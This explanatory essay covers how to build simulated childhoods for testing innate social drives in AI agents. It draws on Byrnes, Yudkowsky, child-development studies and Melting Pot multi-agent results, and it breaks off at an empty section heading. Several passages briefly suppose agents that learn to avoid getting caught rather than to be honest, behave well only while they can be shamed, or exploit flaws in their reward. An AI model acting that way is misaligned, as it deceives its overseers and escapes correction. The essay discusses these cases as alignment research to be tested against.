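# Designing simulated environments for artificial social development

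## Why testing a social drive requires a simulated upbringing

A simulated environment for social development is a virtual world in which artificial agents, in some sense, grow up among other agents. Researchers build such worlds to study cooperation, infant learning, language and much else, and also to test social drives. A social drive is an innate part of an agent's reward function (the rule that scores each moment as good or bad for the agent) that responds to other agents, such as pleasure at another's relief. Some AI safety researchers would like to give future systems drives modelled on human ones, hoping that the systems would then come to care about people roughly as people sometimes come to care about each other. A candidate drive is a proposed social drive written precisely enough to put into a simulated agent and test. Before anyone relies on one, researchers need to know how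 an agent with that drive develops. Reading the drive's code is not enough, because the drive acts only through what the agent goes on to learn.

### Reward, with a small example

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, at each step, and the learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to more reward over time. An episode is one run of the simulated world from start to reset, and an agent may go through millions of them.

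The reward function is usually a tiny part of the program, but it has a large effect on what the program learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of a program that learns a board game from a reward of +1 for winning and –1 for losing. The program gets better at winning, but if the two rewards were swapped, it would get better at losing.

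In a simple example, two agents, A and B, move on a grid of squares. An apple is worth 1 to whichever agent eats it. A can reach one apple. Three more are behind a gate, where only B can reach them, and only A can work the lever that opens the gate. Each episode is long enough for A to reach its own apple or the lever, but not both. Under these rules, A's environment payoff, meaning its reward apart from any social drive, is 1 for eating the apple and 0 for working the lever. A moves at random at first, but after enough episodes it goes straight to its apple.

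Suppose a researcher then adds a crude social drive, so that A also receives half a point whenever B eats. Pulling the lever now earns A 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points, so A can learn to open the gate. More generally, if the drive has strength *w* and *n* apples are behind the gate, A does better by opening it whenever *w* × *n* is greater than 1.

B is also learning, which complicates the test. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, each by trial and error from its own reward, so each agent is a changing part of the others' environment. While B still moves at random, it may eat no apples even when the gate is open, and A may give up on the lever before B learns to walk through. How A develops therefore depends partly on when B learns to use the gate, even if A's drive is the same.

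### Drives plus experience

Byrnes works at the Astera Institute on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI with human-level general intelligence that learns in the way brains do. He proposes that appropriate innate social drives, combined with appropriate life experience, yield an AI with prosocial goals. He bases this on a model of the brain set out in his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). In this model, a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts from random settings and builds up a person's whole understanding of the world. A "Steering Subsystem", in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains logic that the genes specify. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the first subsystem could learn almost anything, and the second determines what it has to learn.

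So nobody can write a kind goal directly into such an agent. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes an innate drive, which is a circuit that emits reward, from a desire, which is a learned concept that was active just before some reward and has come to seem good in itself. A desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. The designer controls the drive, but the agent acquires its desires through experience. Connecting the two is hard because learned concepts have no labels. Some pattern of activity in the learned part of the agent will represent "my friend is hurt", and the innate circuit has to respond to that pattern even though nobody has marked it in advance.

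Byrnes considers two candidate drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward gives an agent positive reward for thinking that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and negative reward for thinking that the friend feels displeasure. Approval Reward is the same mechanism in the special case where the other person is thinking about the agent. Byrnes argues that it leads people to want friends and those they admire to like them, to want credit and fear blame, to follow norms, and eventually to feel pride when they imagine how they would look to people they admire, even with nobody there. (Both drives also have versions that apply to enemies, pleasure in their suffering and pleasure in provoking them, which he would leave out.) He would combine the two drives because he distrusts Sympathy Reward alone. An agent with only a powerful desire for others to feel pleasure might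 put them on a heroin drip whether they liked it or not, while Approval Reward pushes an agent to respect people's preferences.

This theory is about humans, and whether it applies to machines is uncertain. Byrnes (2026) points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that human social instincts have always come together with a human body, a human culture and human speed, so the same drives need not produce the same behaviour in an AI. Because an AI will not resemble people in every respect, its designers cannot rely only on how people turn out. They need an account of how drives and experience combine, which nobody has yet written. Simulated upbringings are one way to collect evidence for such an account. They are also practical, since a human family could hardly keep pace with software that learns many times faster than a child. However, Byrnes doubts that tests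 in a closed simulation could establish safety on their own.

### Levers without machinery

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why raising an AI in a loving family, as people often suggest, would not be enough to make it kind. In a human child, a loving upbringing works on machinery that natural selection put there. The upbringing is like the lever in a science-fiction plot he recalls. The heroes board an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry a lever off its bridge and carry it home, and then their own ship can pass through asteroids too. The plot treats the lever as if it worked without the machinery behind it. This mistake is easy to make in real life because the lever is visible and moves, while the machinery is hidden and constant.

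His supporting argument comes from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it also needs a sensor for cold and a connection from the sensor to the coat. A careless observer who sees the coat appear in cold weather credits the cold, overlooking the machinery. Absorbing culture is a far more elaborate response of the same kind, so a lizard sent to college would not absorb it. Likewise, an AI that seeks only to maximise the number of paperclips will still do so after a childhood with loving parents. Byrnes agrees, and adds the example of people who have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth as members of the family and sometimes lost a limb as a result.

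The argument defeats the plan of relying on upbringing alone. It does less damage to Byrnes's plan, which puts the machinery in first, but Yudkowsky objects to that plan too. He argues that the human machinery is sloppy and noisy, and works as well as it does only because of millions of years of trial and error under particular conditions. He adds that unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on kind parents. Byrnes can reply that he does not mean to copy all of human nature, and would drop the parts behind spite. But a conditional drive would still be complex, because it has a sensor and a connection, and either may fail in a new setting. If anything, this is a reason to test such drives harder.

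The converse also matters for designing tests. Yudkowsky warns against expecting an environmental cue to work on a system that lacks the machinery to respond to it. An experimenter also has to worry about a system that has the machinery but never receives the cue, just as an animal with good genes for a winter coat will stay thin-coated in a heated laboratory.

### Whether childhood lasts

One might still doubt that childhood matters enough to simulate. Byrnes revised his account of the question in January 2026, and his changes partly support that doubt and partly weaken it.

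The first half plays down the importance of childhood. A brain-like AI would learn continually, with no point at which training stops and use begins. Its programmers choose its childhood environment, but sooner or later it lives in the real world, which they do not choose. There it will settle into whatever habits of thought and action suit it best, given its reward function and the world around it. Byrnes compares this to grown children who move to a distant city and find that a way of life quite unlike their parents' suits them better. As a first approximation, he thinks designers who care about the long run should mostly forget about the childhood environment. This fits his view of human genetics. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes (2023) holds that adult personality is mostly independent of how parents raised the person, at least within the typical range and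 excluding abuse and neglect.

That last qualification matters here because children within the typical range all have bodies, caregivers and other people around them. Findings about these children concern differences between adequate childhoods, but a simulated childhood may well lack whole components that they all had.

The second half of the revision restores some of childhood's importance. People from very different cultures and religions hold systematically different views of a good life, and severe childhood deprivation has even more drastic effects. Perhaps everyone would drift to the culture that suited them if they had unlimited time, but time is limited, and Byrnes expects a powerful AI to take irreversible actions quickly. Such an AI could also edit its own code far more easily than a person can edit a brain, and it might make the desires it happened to have when young permanent.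 Designers could deliberately do something similar by limiting later updates to an agent's desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers this as a guard against the agent learning to exploit flaws in its reward. The crudest version switches the updates off after a set time. Limiting updates makes the result path-dependent, meaning that where the agent ends up depends on the order in which things happened to it.

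If later life can overwrite childhood, an experimenter learns little from seeing an agent share its food at the end of its upbringing until the agent has been moved to an unfamiliar world and allowed to keep learning there. If early desires can become permanent, the agent's state at the end of childhood is a result in its own right. A thorough test would have to examine both possibilities.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drive

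Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A poor environment can undermine validity in two basic ways.

In one, a working drive never shows in behaviour. Suppose the drive in the gate example still has strength 0.5, but there is only a single apple behind the gate. The lever is now worth 0.5 to A and its own apple is worth 1, so a well-trained A never opens the gate, and an experimenter who knew only A's behaviour would conclude that the drive had failed. *Social drives 1* lists subtler cases, in which Sympathy Reward fails to respond to real suffering: a person may not be paying attention, may not register the sufferer as a person, may see an enemy or someone of no importance, or may think the sufferer is doing fine. An agent with this drive finds another's suffering unpleasant, so it has a reason to bring such failures about, and the simplest way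 is to look away. An experimenter who sees an agent turn its back on a distressed companion might therefore record a lack of sympathy when sympathy was the reason it turned away. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward helps keep people looking, because it is pleasant to imagine oneself as compassionate. If he is right, testing Sympathy Reward alone could make it look weaker than it would be alongside Approval Reward.

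The opposite error is to detect a drive that is absent. Suppose the open gate lets A in as well as B. An A with no social drive may now learn to open it to get the apples, and B eats some of them as a side effect. The environment payoff is then a confound, a second cause that could have produced the same behaviour as the drive under test. Confounds also occur in human upbringing. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a child whose parents punish it for stealing, and who learns some combination of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". If the parents noticed every theft, nobody could tell the two lessons apart. Byrnes finds the same ambiguity in the reward function, where a penalty for lying is the same signal as a penalty for getting caught lying, because only a detected lie can be penalised.

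One safeguard is to raise a twin agent in the same world with the drive switched off. If the twin opens the gate just as often, the drive doesn't explain the behavior. If the twin leaves it shut, the drive made a difference in that world, but its effect in other worlds remains unknown. This comparison doesn't help with the first error, because two agents that never get a chance to be kind will look alike. Avoiding that error requires a richer world, but each addition brings new payoffs. For example, if B is able to express gratitude, it may also be able to reward the agent.

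### What the environment should supply

How much of a human childhood a test must reproduce is open to dispute. Byrnes suspects that children learn more by watching people than by interacting with them, and that an AI might get most of its social education from videos, with interaction as a supplement. But a world that leaves something out can say little about a drive that depends on it, and the two drives he describes depend on quite a lot. Eight things stand out:

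- Caregivers, who feed, protect, comfort or teach an agent that cannot yet manage alone. They are the first candidates for the place of "friend" in both drives.
- Peers of roughly equal standing, whose liking the agent can win or lose and whose interests sometimes collide with its own.
- Channels of expression. Byrnes thinks that human social drives attach to others through innate sensitivity to faces, gait, the sounds of speech and soft touch, and an agent that perceives its companions as coloured squares has none of these to go on.
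- Bodily need, so that distress has a cause, relief is possible and help costs the helper something.
- Kin, together with strangers. A drive that responds only to family is a different drive from one that reaches further, and only a world with both can separate them.
- Reputation, since Approval Reward concerns what others think of the agent. The world also needs private moments, to distinguish good conduct from caution.
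- Time, enough for desires to form, for those that no longer predict reward to fade, and for a life after childhood.
- Unequal power, because an agent that behaves well only while others are able to catch and shame it may stop when they no longer can.

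## What a human childhood contains, and what happens when parts are missing

A designer who accepts that a simulated childhood needs caregivers, peers and time still has to decide how many caregivers and how much time to provide. Studies of human childhood can guide these choices. Researchers have put cameras and audio recorders on infants and followed small children around forest camps for whole days to measure what children usually get. The best evidence on whether children need all of it comes from children and animals who went without some of it.

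### Waking hours

Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, used published sleep norms to estimate that an infant has been awake for about 800 hours at three months and 3,100 hours at eleven months. Another month at the same pace brings the total to about 3,400 on the first birthday. For later ages, the middle of the ranges in the US National Sleep Foundation's guidelines leaves 11.5 waking hours a day at ages one and two, 12.5 from three to five, 14 from six to thirteen and 15 from fourteen to seventeen. The sum is then:

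- First year: 3,400 hours
- Ages 1 and 2: 2 × 365 × 11.5 ≈ 8,400 hours
- Ages 3 and 4: 2 × 365 × 12.5 ≈ 9,100 hours, making about 21,000 by the fifth birthday
- Age 5: 365 × 12.5 ≈ 4,600 hours
- Ages 6 to 13: 8 × 365 × 14 ≈ 40,900 hours
- Ages 14 to 17: 4 × 365 × 15 = 21,900 hours, making about 88,000 by the eighteenth birthday

If children after infancy really sleep an hour more or less than this, the two totals shift by about 1,500 and 6,200 hours.

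An agent that made one decision per second would make about 76 million decisions in 21,000 hours. Many training runs are longer than that in total, but they consist of short episodes. A billion steps could be split into a million episodes of a thousand steps. At that rate, each episode would last about seventeen minutes, which is too short for a relationship to develop much history.

### Speech and faces

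Researchers measure the speech around a child with a small recorder in the child's clothing and software that estimates who is talking. For *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds wore such recorders, which picked up an average of 17,267 adult words a day, or about 6.3 million a year. The daily counts ranged from 4,228 to 34,418, although some of that variation must come from differences between days rather than between homes. The software counts any adult word spoken within about ten feet (*How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*), so adults talking to each other may account for much of the total. The count also leaves out the speech of other children, which *Beyond adult speech* (Bulgarelli, 2026) describes as an important and neglected part of what children learn from.

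Children who hear more adult speech tend to vocalise more themselves. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1001 children from 6 continents*, analysed over 40,000 hours of recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. For every 100 extra adult vocalisations an hour, children produced about 27 more of their own. The mother's level of education made no detectable difference. This correlation could arise because talkative children draw adults into conversation, or because talkative parents pass on genes that make their children talkative. Tseltal Maya children in Mexico hear only a few minutes of speech addressed to them each hour, yet they say their first words and first word combinations at the usual ages.

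To measure how often infants see faces, Jayaraman and colleagues gave head cameras to the families of 22 infants in Indiana and coded one frame for every five seconds of video. Faces were in view for about a quarter of the youngest infants' waking time and about a twelfth of the oldest infants'. Most of the faces belonged to a few people, and the youngest infants usually saw them from less than two feet away. *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* (Nikolov and D'Souza, 2026) used a camera with a much taller field of view on 29 children aged 2 to 30 months and found a face in 19.6% of frames during play at home. Faces in the upper part of the picture became more common and then less common again during the second year. A simulated infant with a low, narrow view might therefore miss the face of an adult standing beside it.

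Children also don't always look at the faces in view. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* reports that eye-tracking studies find only 2–12% of children's visual attention goes to faces. An experimenter testing a drive that responds to expressions would need to record both how often faces are in the agent's view and how often it looks at them, because an agent that doesn't respond to distress may be ignoring it or may never have had it in view.

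### Who looks after the child

In *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel (2023) followed 18 children aged up to four in the Republic of Congo, each for twelve daylight hours. People other than the mother provided 40–50% of the care. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the study, someone responded to 99% of crying bouts, usually within 25 seconds and never by scolding.

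The number of caregivers depends on what counts as care. The university's announcement, *Hunter-gatherer approach to childcare* (2023), gives up to 15, and *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women* gives up to 20 a day. But the four most involved helpers provided over 90% of the physical contact and close care from people other than the mother, so the relevant number for a designer is probably closer to five than to 15.

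Many of the helpers are children. Salali writes in SAPIENS's *To Raise Children, We Must First Raise Parents* that young helpers as a group were more involved than fathers or grandmothers. In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) put proximity sensors on people in BaYaka camps and among the Agta of the Philippines. They found that siblings, other young people and unrelated campmates spent the most time near small children, but the sensors could not distinguish helping from sitting nearby.

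Childcare arrangements differ between societies, though less than their reputations suggest. Anthropologists have long treated the !Xun of Namibia and the Baka of Cameroon as examples of mother-centred and shared care, respectively. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares observations of 40 children across the two groups, made with the same method. Mothers held their children in 16% of the observed intervals among the !Xun and 17% among the Baka, while other people held them in 9% and 15%. In both societies, children nearing their fifth birthday spent about 60% of the observed time in mixed-age groups with no adult taking part, so a simulated world containing one child and one adult would leave out most of their day.

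Western households are smaller. The British families in Nikolov and D'Souza's study had a median of two adults. In the American Time Use Survey, for which the US government asks adults to account for one day, adults living with a child under six spend roughly two to two and a half hours a day on childcare as their main activity. That figure counts an adult's time and excludes minding a child while cooking, so it isn't directly comparable to the BaYaka hours.

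| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours by the fifth birthday | about 21,000 | calculation above |
| Waking hours by the eighteenth birthday | about 88,000 | calculation above |
| Adult words near the child per day, age two | 17,267 on average (4,228–34,418) | *Growing Up in a Digital World* |
| Turns of conversation with adults per day, age two | 829 on average (100–1,721) | *Growing Up in a Digital World* |
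| Time with a face in view, per waking hour | 15 minutes in the first months, 5 minutes near the first birthday | Jayaraman and colleagues |
| Total time with a face in view | 210 hours by three months, 620 by eleven months | Jayaraman and colleagues |
| Different faces in a few hours of video | 8.2 on average (2–20) | Jayaraman and colleagues |
| Physical contact per day, BaYaka | 9.2 hours under 18 months, 7 hours from then to age four | Simply Psychology |
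| Close care per day, BaYaka | 8.8 hours under 18 months, 3.9 hours from then to age four | Simply Psychology |
| Time alone per day, BaYaka | 15 minutes under 18 months, 36 minutes from then to age four | Simply Psychology |
| Caregivers per child | more than five among the BaYaka; one for every five two-year-olds in UK nurseries | *Hunter-gatherer approach to childcare* |
| Main-activity childcare per adult per day, US homes with a child under six | roughly 2–2.5 hours | American Time Use Survey |

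The BaYaka figures come from only 18 children. Chaudhary also warns that much of human psychology evolved to be flexible, so children in general may not need everything BaYaka children receive.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

At the start of this century, many abandoned children in Romania lived in state institutions that fed and housed them but gave them little individual attention. The review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports twelve children per caregiver. Comparing these children with adopted ones would not show how institutional care affected them, because families may choose the healthier children.

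The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions in the city, excluding those with conditions such as genetic syndromes and fetal alcohol syndrome. They drew names from a hat to place half of the children with foster families they had found and trained, while the other half stayed in institutional care. The study followed both groups to age 16, along with a comparison group of 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

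Attachment is a child's lasting bond with a particular caregiver, to whom the child turns for comfort. Researchers commonly assess it by having the caregiver leave the room briefly and watching what the child does when the caregiver returns. A securely attached child who is upset typically seeks contact with the caregiver and then settles. Anna Smyke and colleagues assessed the Bucharest children at 42 months. About half of the foster group were securely attached, compared with fewer than one in five of those assigned to stay in institutions and about two-thirds of the children raised in their own families. Within the foster group, secure attachment was more common among children placed before the age of two.

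Other results also favoured foster care, though to different degrees. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* distinguishes inhibited symptoms, such as seldom seeking comfort from anyone, from disinhibited ones, such as readily going off with a stranger. In Bucharest, inhibited symptoms decreased faster than disinhibited ones when care improved. Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) tested mental development at 42 months and found average scores of about 77 in the institutional group, 86 in the foster group and 103 in the family-raised group. Foster children placed before 18 months averaged about 94, and those placed after 30 months about 80. Some benefits lasted, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports less irritability in the foster group at age 16.

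The trial probably understates the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution. The researchers did not interfere when children in the institutional group later moved to families. By about age 12, children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*.

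The findings on age at placement are harder to interpret, because children were randomly assigned to foster care but their age at placement was not randomized. A child placed at 12 months had spent less time in an institution than one placed at 30 months, and by the assessment at 42 months had spent 30 months in a family rather than 12. The earlier child's advantage could come from receiving family care during a period when it matters more, from the shorter deprivation, or from the longer recovery. The trial also can't show which part of foster care helped, since the children gained a stable caregiver, more conversation, more touch and a household all at once.

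### Monkeys reared in isolation

Experiments on monkeys removed parts of childhood more completely than any study of children could. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin raised infant rhesus monkeys without mothers. Some infants had a wire figure that supplied milk and a cloth-covered one that did not, and they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Others had no contact with any animal from birth. Those released after three months were badly shaken at first but soon played with other monkeys. Those released after six or twelve months hardly played and could not defend themselves.

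Presumably, these monkeys were born with the same social drives as any others, but an observer who saw only the adults might have concluded that the species had no interest in company. Part of the damage was reversible. In 1972 Stephen Suomi and Harlow reported that monkeys isolated for six months recovered most normal social behaviour after months of regular meetings with younger monkeys, who clung to them and did not attack. Neither the damage nor the recovery establishes how much social contact human children need at minimum, since rhesus monkeys mature several times faster.

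### Why ordinary homes seem to matter so little

Twin and adoption studies seem to point in the opposite direction. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose a trait's variation has a genetic part *A*, a part *C* due to whatever makes children in the same home alike, and a remainder *E*. On the simplest assumptions, the correlation is *A* + *C* between identical twins and ½*A* + *C* between fraternal twins, so *C* is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one.

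For adult personality questionnaires, typical correlations are about 0.45 and 0.22. That makes *C* = 2 × 0.22 – 0.45 = –0.01, which is effectively zero, while *A* is 0.46 and *E* is 0.55. The method can underestimate *C* if genes act in combination, because such effects make identical twins especially alike. Adoption studies do not share this weakness, and they agree. Unrelated children who grow up in one home are, as adults, barely more alike in personality than strangers. (The home matters more for some other outcomes, including religious affiliation and years of schooling.)

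These findings are consistent with the Bucharest results because, like Byrnes's claim about parenting, they concern differences between adequate homes. An input that all of those homes supply equally contributes nothing to *C*. The samples include little severe neglect, because adoption agencies screen parents and severely neglectful families rarely volunteer for twin studies.

Suppose that some social ability improves with each daily hour of attentive care up to two hours, and not beyond that. If ordinary homes provide between three and nine hours, the differences between them have no effect, while an institution that provides half an hour does serious harm. Now suppose instead that every extra hour helps, without limit, but ordinary homes all provide almost exactly four hours. In both cases, twin studies would find little or no effect of the home, and the institution would do harm. But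 a designer could safely vary care above two hours only in the first case.

### Which inputs seem to have a minimum

Telling these cases apart requires inputs that vary widely among children who still develop normally. The amount of adult speech differed about eightfold between the two-year-olds' recorded days, and Tseltal children start talking on time even though little speech is addressed to them. The number of caregivers also varies, as do their ages, their kinship to the child and how they divide the work. Cultures also differ widely in the balance between teaching children and letting them watch. A simulation could probably vary all of these inputs without falling outside human experience, although nobody has shown that such variation leaves every social trait unaffected.

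The strongest candidate for a minimum requirement is a small, stable set of caregivers who respond to the individual child, starting early in life. The Bucharest children had many adults around them over time and still fared badly, while BaYaka children have many caregivers but get most of their care from a few. This minimum is an inference, because the Bucharest trial changed everything at once and nobody has measured outcomes at intermediate levels of care. The monkey experiments suggest that some contact with other young animals is also necessary, and that late contact may repair some of the damage. Nobody knows whether repair becomes impossible after a certain age, or what that age would be.

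A simulation can separate causes that the Bucharest researchers could not. A designer could start with a world that amply provides every input, confirm that a candidate drive produces the expected behaviour there, and then remove one input at a time. Care could begin early or late and last a short or a long time, in all four combinations, with each agent tested after the same interval. The large *E* in the twin studies is a reason to raise many copies of each agent. Even identical twins from one home differ considerably in personality, partly because of measurement error and partly because of experiences they do not share, so a single upbringing may be weak evidence about the drive.

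Such an experiment would find the minimum for the agent, which might differ from the minimum for a human. For example, how much care an agent with Sympathy Reward needs before it regards anybody as a friend would depend on how it learns. It might need far fewer hours than a child's 21,000, or only one caregiver.

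## Melting Pot: social dilemmas with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, is a collection of small multiplayer game worlds for testing how artificial agents behave among partners they have never met. Its agents have almost nothing like a human childhood, since they can move and feed themselves from the first step and hardly any of them has a caregiver. They do have peers whose interests partly conflict with their own. Several experiments with the suite compare agents that have a simple social drive with agents that lack one.

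### How a test works

The designers, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, build each test from two parts. The substrate is the physical game world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of unfamiliar, already trained agents that take some of the places in the game. A substrate with a background population is a scenario. A test then runs as follows:

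1. A researcher trains a group of agents in the substrate by any method. In the 2021 experiments each agent trained for a billion steps, always in the company of its own group. Most episodes lasted 1,000 steps, which makes about a million episodes.
2. Learning stops. The agents can still remember what has happened in the current episode, but nothing that happens from now on changes what they have learned.
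3. Some of these frozen agents enter a scenario. In "resident" mode they outnumber the background agents, and in "visitor" mode the background agents outnumber them. The 2021 version also has a "universalization" test, in which copies of a single agent fill every place.
4. The researcher averages the rewards of the tested agents. This is the per-capita return, and it leaves out whatever the background agents earned.
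5. To make scenarios comparable, the researcher rescales the return *R* to (*R* – worst) / (best – worst), so that the worst agent in that scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The comparison includes an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter", which trained for its own reward in the scenario itself.

The designers kept the worlds simple because a new test environment for reinforcement learning can take as much work to build as a new computer game. Replacing the players in an existing game takes much less work. The tested agents already know the map and the rules, so a fall in their score is mostly due to the new players. Other laboratories can repeat the test because every algorithm faces the same background agents.

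Making the background agents sometimes took ingenuity. One scenario needed partners that would guard one of two entrances to an orchard and leave half the apples to someone else. The designers did not know how to train an agent to trust, so during training they penalised the agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The resulting agents look like trustworthy partners, but they have only learned not to cross the line.

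Melting Pot freezes agents during testing, and a drive acts only through learning. A score can therefore show how well the habits an agent formed under a drive work with unfamiliar partners, but not whether the agent would keep those habits if it continued learning among them.

### Who eats the last apple

In the substrate Commons Harvest: Open, players walk around a field and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The chance that an eaten apple grows back at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. It is 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. If players eat every apple in a patch, none will grow back there until the reset.

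In a square patch of four apples, a replacement takes 1 / 0.025 = 40 steps on average if players eat an apple only when all four are there. An episode of 1,000 steps then yields about 25 new apples, or 29 with the original four, which the players can eat at the end. A player who eats all four right away gets 4 apples, but none grow back, so the group loses the other 25. If sixteen players share the patch equally, however, each gets only 29 / 16 ≈ 1.8 apples by holding back. With seven or fewer players, each gets more than 4, provided that everyone else holds back too.

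A social drive can make restraint the better choice. Suppose the player also receives *w* points for each apple that somebody else eats, like agent A in the gate example. If the other fifteen players also show restraint, they will eat about 27.2 apples between them, so restraint is worth 1.8 + 27.2*w* to the player, which exceeds 4 once *w* is above roughly 0.08. But if one of them is about to clear the patch anyway, leaving the apples earns the player only 4*w*, which is less than 4 for any *w* below 1. A weak drive could therefore sustain existing cooperation but fail to start it.

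Leibo and colleagues trained agents here with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. A selfish agent learned from its own reward. A prosocial agent learned from the average reward of all the players, which amounts to a social drive with *w* = 1. For one of the algorithms, V-MPO, the average number of apples per tested agent was:

| Company | Selfish | Prosocial | Acting at random |
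|---|---|---|---|
| 16 agents from the same group | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 from the group, 2 intruders | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 from the group, 6 intruders | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |

Sixteen selfish agents playing together collected about 260 apples, while sixteen prosocial agents collected about 1,050. Agents acting at random collected 480, more than the selfish agents, which had learned to gather food efficiently. The random agents were presumably too clumsy to strip the patches.

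The intruders ate without restraint and readily fired a beam that temporarily removes other players from the game. With two intruders present, the prosocial agents still had the highest return of any agents tested, so their score was 1, while the selfish ones scored (16.2 – 10.1) / (24.5 – 10.1) = 0.42. With six intruders, selfish V-MPO scored higher than prosocial V-MPO, 0.94 to 0.77. The best return, 16.7, came from the other two selfish algorithms.

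The agents had probably learned to leave apples on the trees, as the drive would lead them to do, and the intruders ate those apples. The agents' training had not prepared them for such neighbours. An experimenter who saw only the last result might conclude instead that the drive had failed or that the agents had never acquired it.

### Low scores for kind agents

The rest of the 2021 experiments, which covered 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, have the same ambiguity. In Clean Up, seven players eat apples from an orchard that bears fruit only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing and takes a player away from the food. With all three algorithms, selfish agents trained together averaged 0.0 apples each, while the prosocial versions averaged between 37 and 189. The selfish agents serve as controls, otherwise identical but without the social drive, so the difference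 shows a very clear effect of that drive.

Averaged over the suite, however, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. One reason is that pooled reward makes learning harder. An agent that receives the group's average reward cannot easily tell which of its actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while others work. Another reason is that agents trained only with cooperators are easy to exploit. In Stag Hunt, a player earns the most when both it and its partner choose "stag", but nothing if it chooses stag and its partner chooses "hare". Choosing hare always earns a modest reward. Prosocial agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for groups, earned 41.6 each when playing among themselves, while selfish agents earned 29.5. When placed in a population of hare players, the prosocial agents earned 2.4 and the selfish agents earned 26.4.

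Some scenarios reward exploitation by design. One places a single tested agent among seven that nearly always cooperate in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betraying a cooperator earns the most points. The designers say that a rational agent in the tested agent's position would aim to exploit the cooperators. Selfish agents trained with A3C, an older standard algorithm, scored 30.9 there, and prosocial ones scored 5.7. This ranking is correct as a measure of skill at the game, but a test of social drive would need to rank the agents in reverse order.

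A better measure for that purpose is the background agents' reward. Leibo and colleagues proposed this as a secondary measure and found that, on average, background agents did better when the visiting agents were prosocial. The exceptions were mainly cooking and chemistry environments, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to help anyone. This measure still mixes kindness with competence, but it does fall when an agent exploits its partners.

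Other failures had little to do with motives. None of the algorithms produced agents that could cook together. In one of the chemistry worlds, selfish OPRE agents earned 238 each with their usual partners, but only 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. Each agent had apparently learned one part of a job and relied on the others for the rest.

### Version 2.0 and its one childhood

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*. (*marl-jax* (2023), which describes a software framework for such experiments, gives the number of scenarios as over 256.) When they compared the algorithms again, A3C, renamed and given a component that keeps rewards of different sizes on a common scale, rose from last place to first. Differences between algorithms on the suite evidently depend a good deal on such engineering,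 so an experimenter comparing two drives would have to keep all of it fixed.

The rescaled scores can mislead too. In Coins, a player that picks up a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 point, and the partner loses 2. An agent acting at random does so badly that every trained agent scores well by comparison, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

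The new version allows players to have different roles. One substrate, Daycare, has a parent and a child. The child can eat only one kind of fruit. It can pick fruit from shrubs but not from trees, and cannot tell the two apart. The parent can reach everything but cannot see which fruit the child likes, so the child has to show it, for instance by repeatedly trying to pick something out of reach. Both can see how long the child has gone without food. After 200 steps without food, the child throws a tantrum and disappears for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward for eating.

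This comes closer to caregiving than anything else in the suite, but the care is confounded by self-interest. If the child never ate, the parent would lose the use of 100 steps in every 300. Even a parent with no social drive therefore has a reason to feed it, as long as feeding takes less than about a third of the parent's time. The rules of the world make the child's distress count as the parent's loss, just as a coupling in the parent's own reward function would.

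A researcher could turn Daycare into a test of a drive by deleting that rule and giving half of the parents a candidate drive that responds to the child's hunger. The environment would still be a limited model of childhood. The child walks and forages from the start, and in one scenario the parent ignores it, so its best strategy is to stop relying on the parent and look for shrubs.

### The 2023 contest

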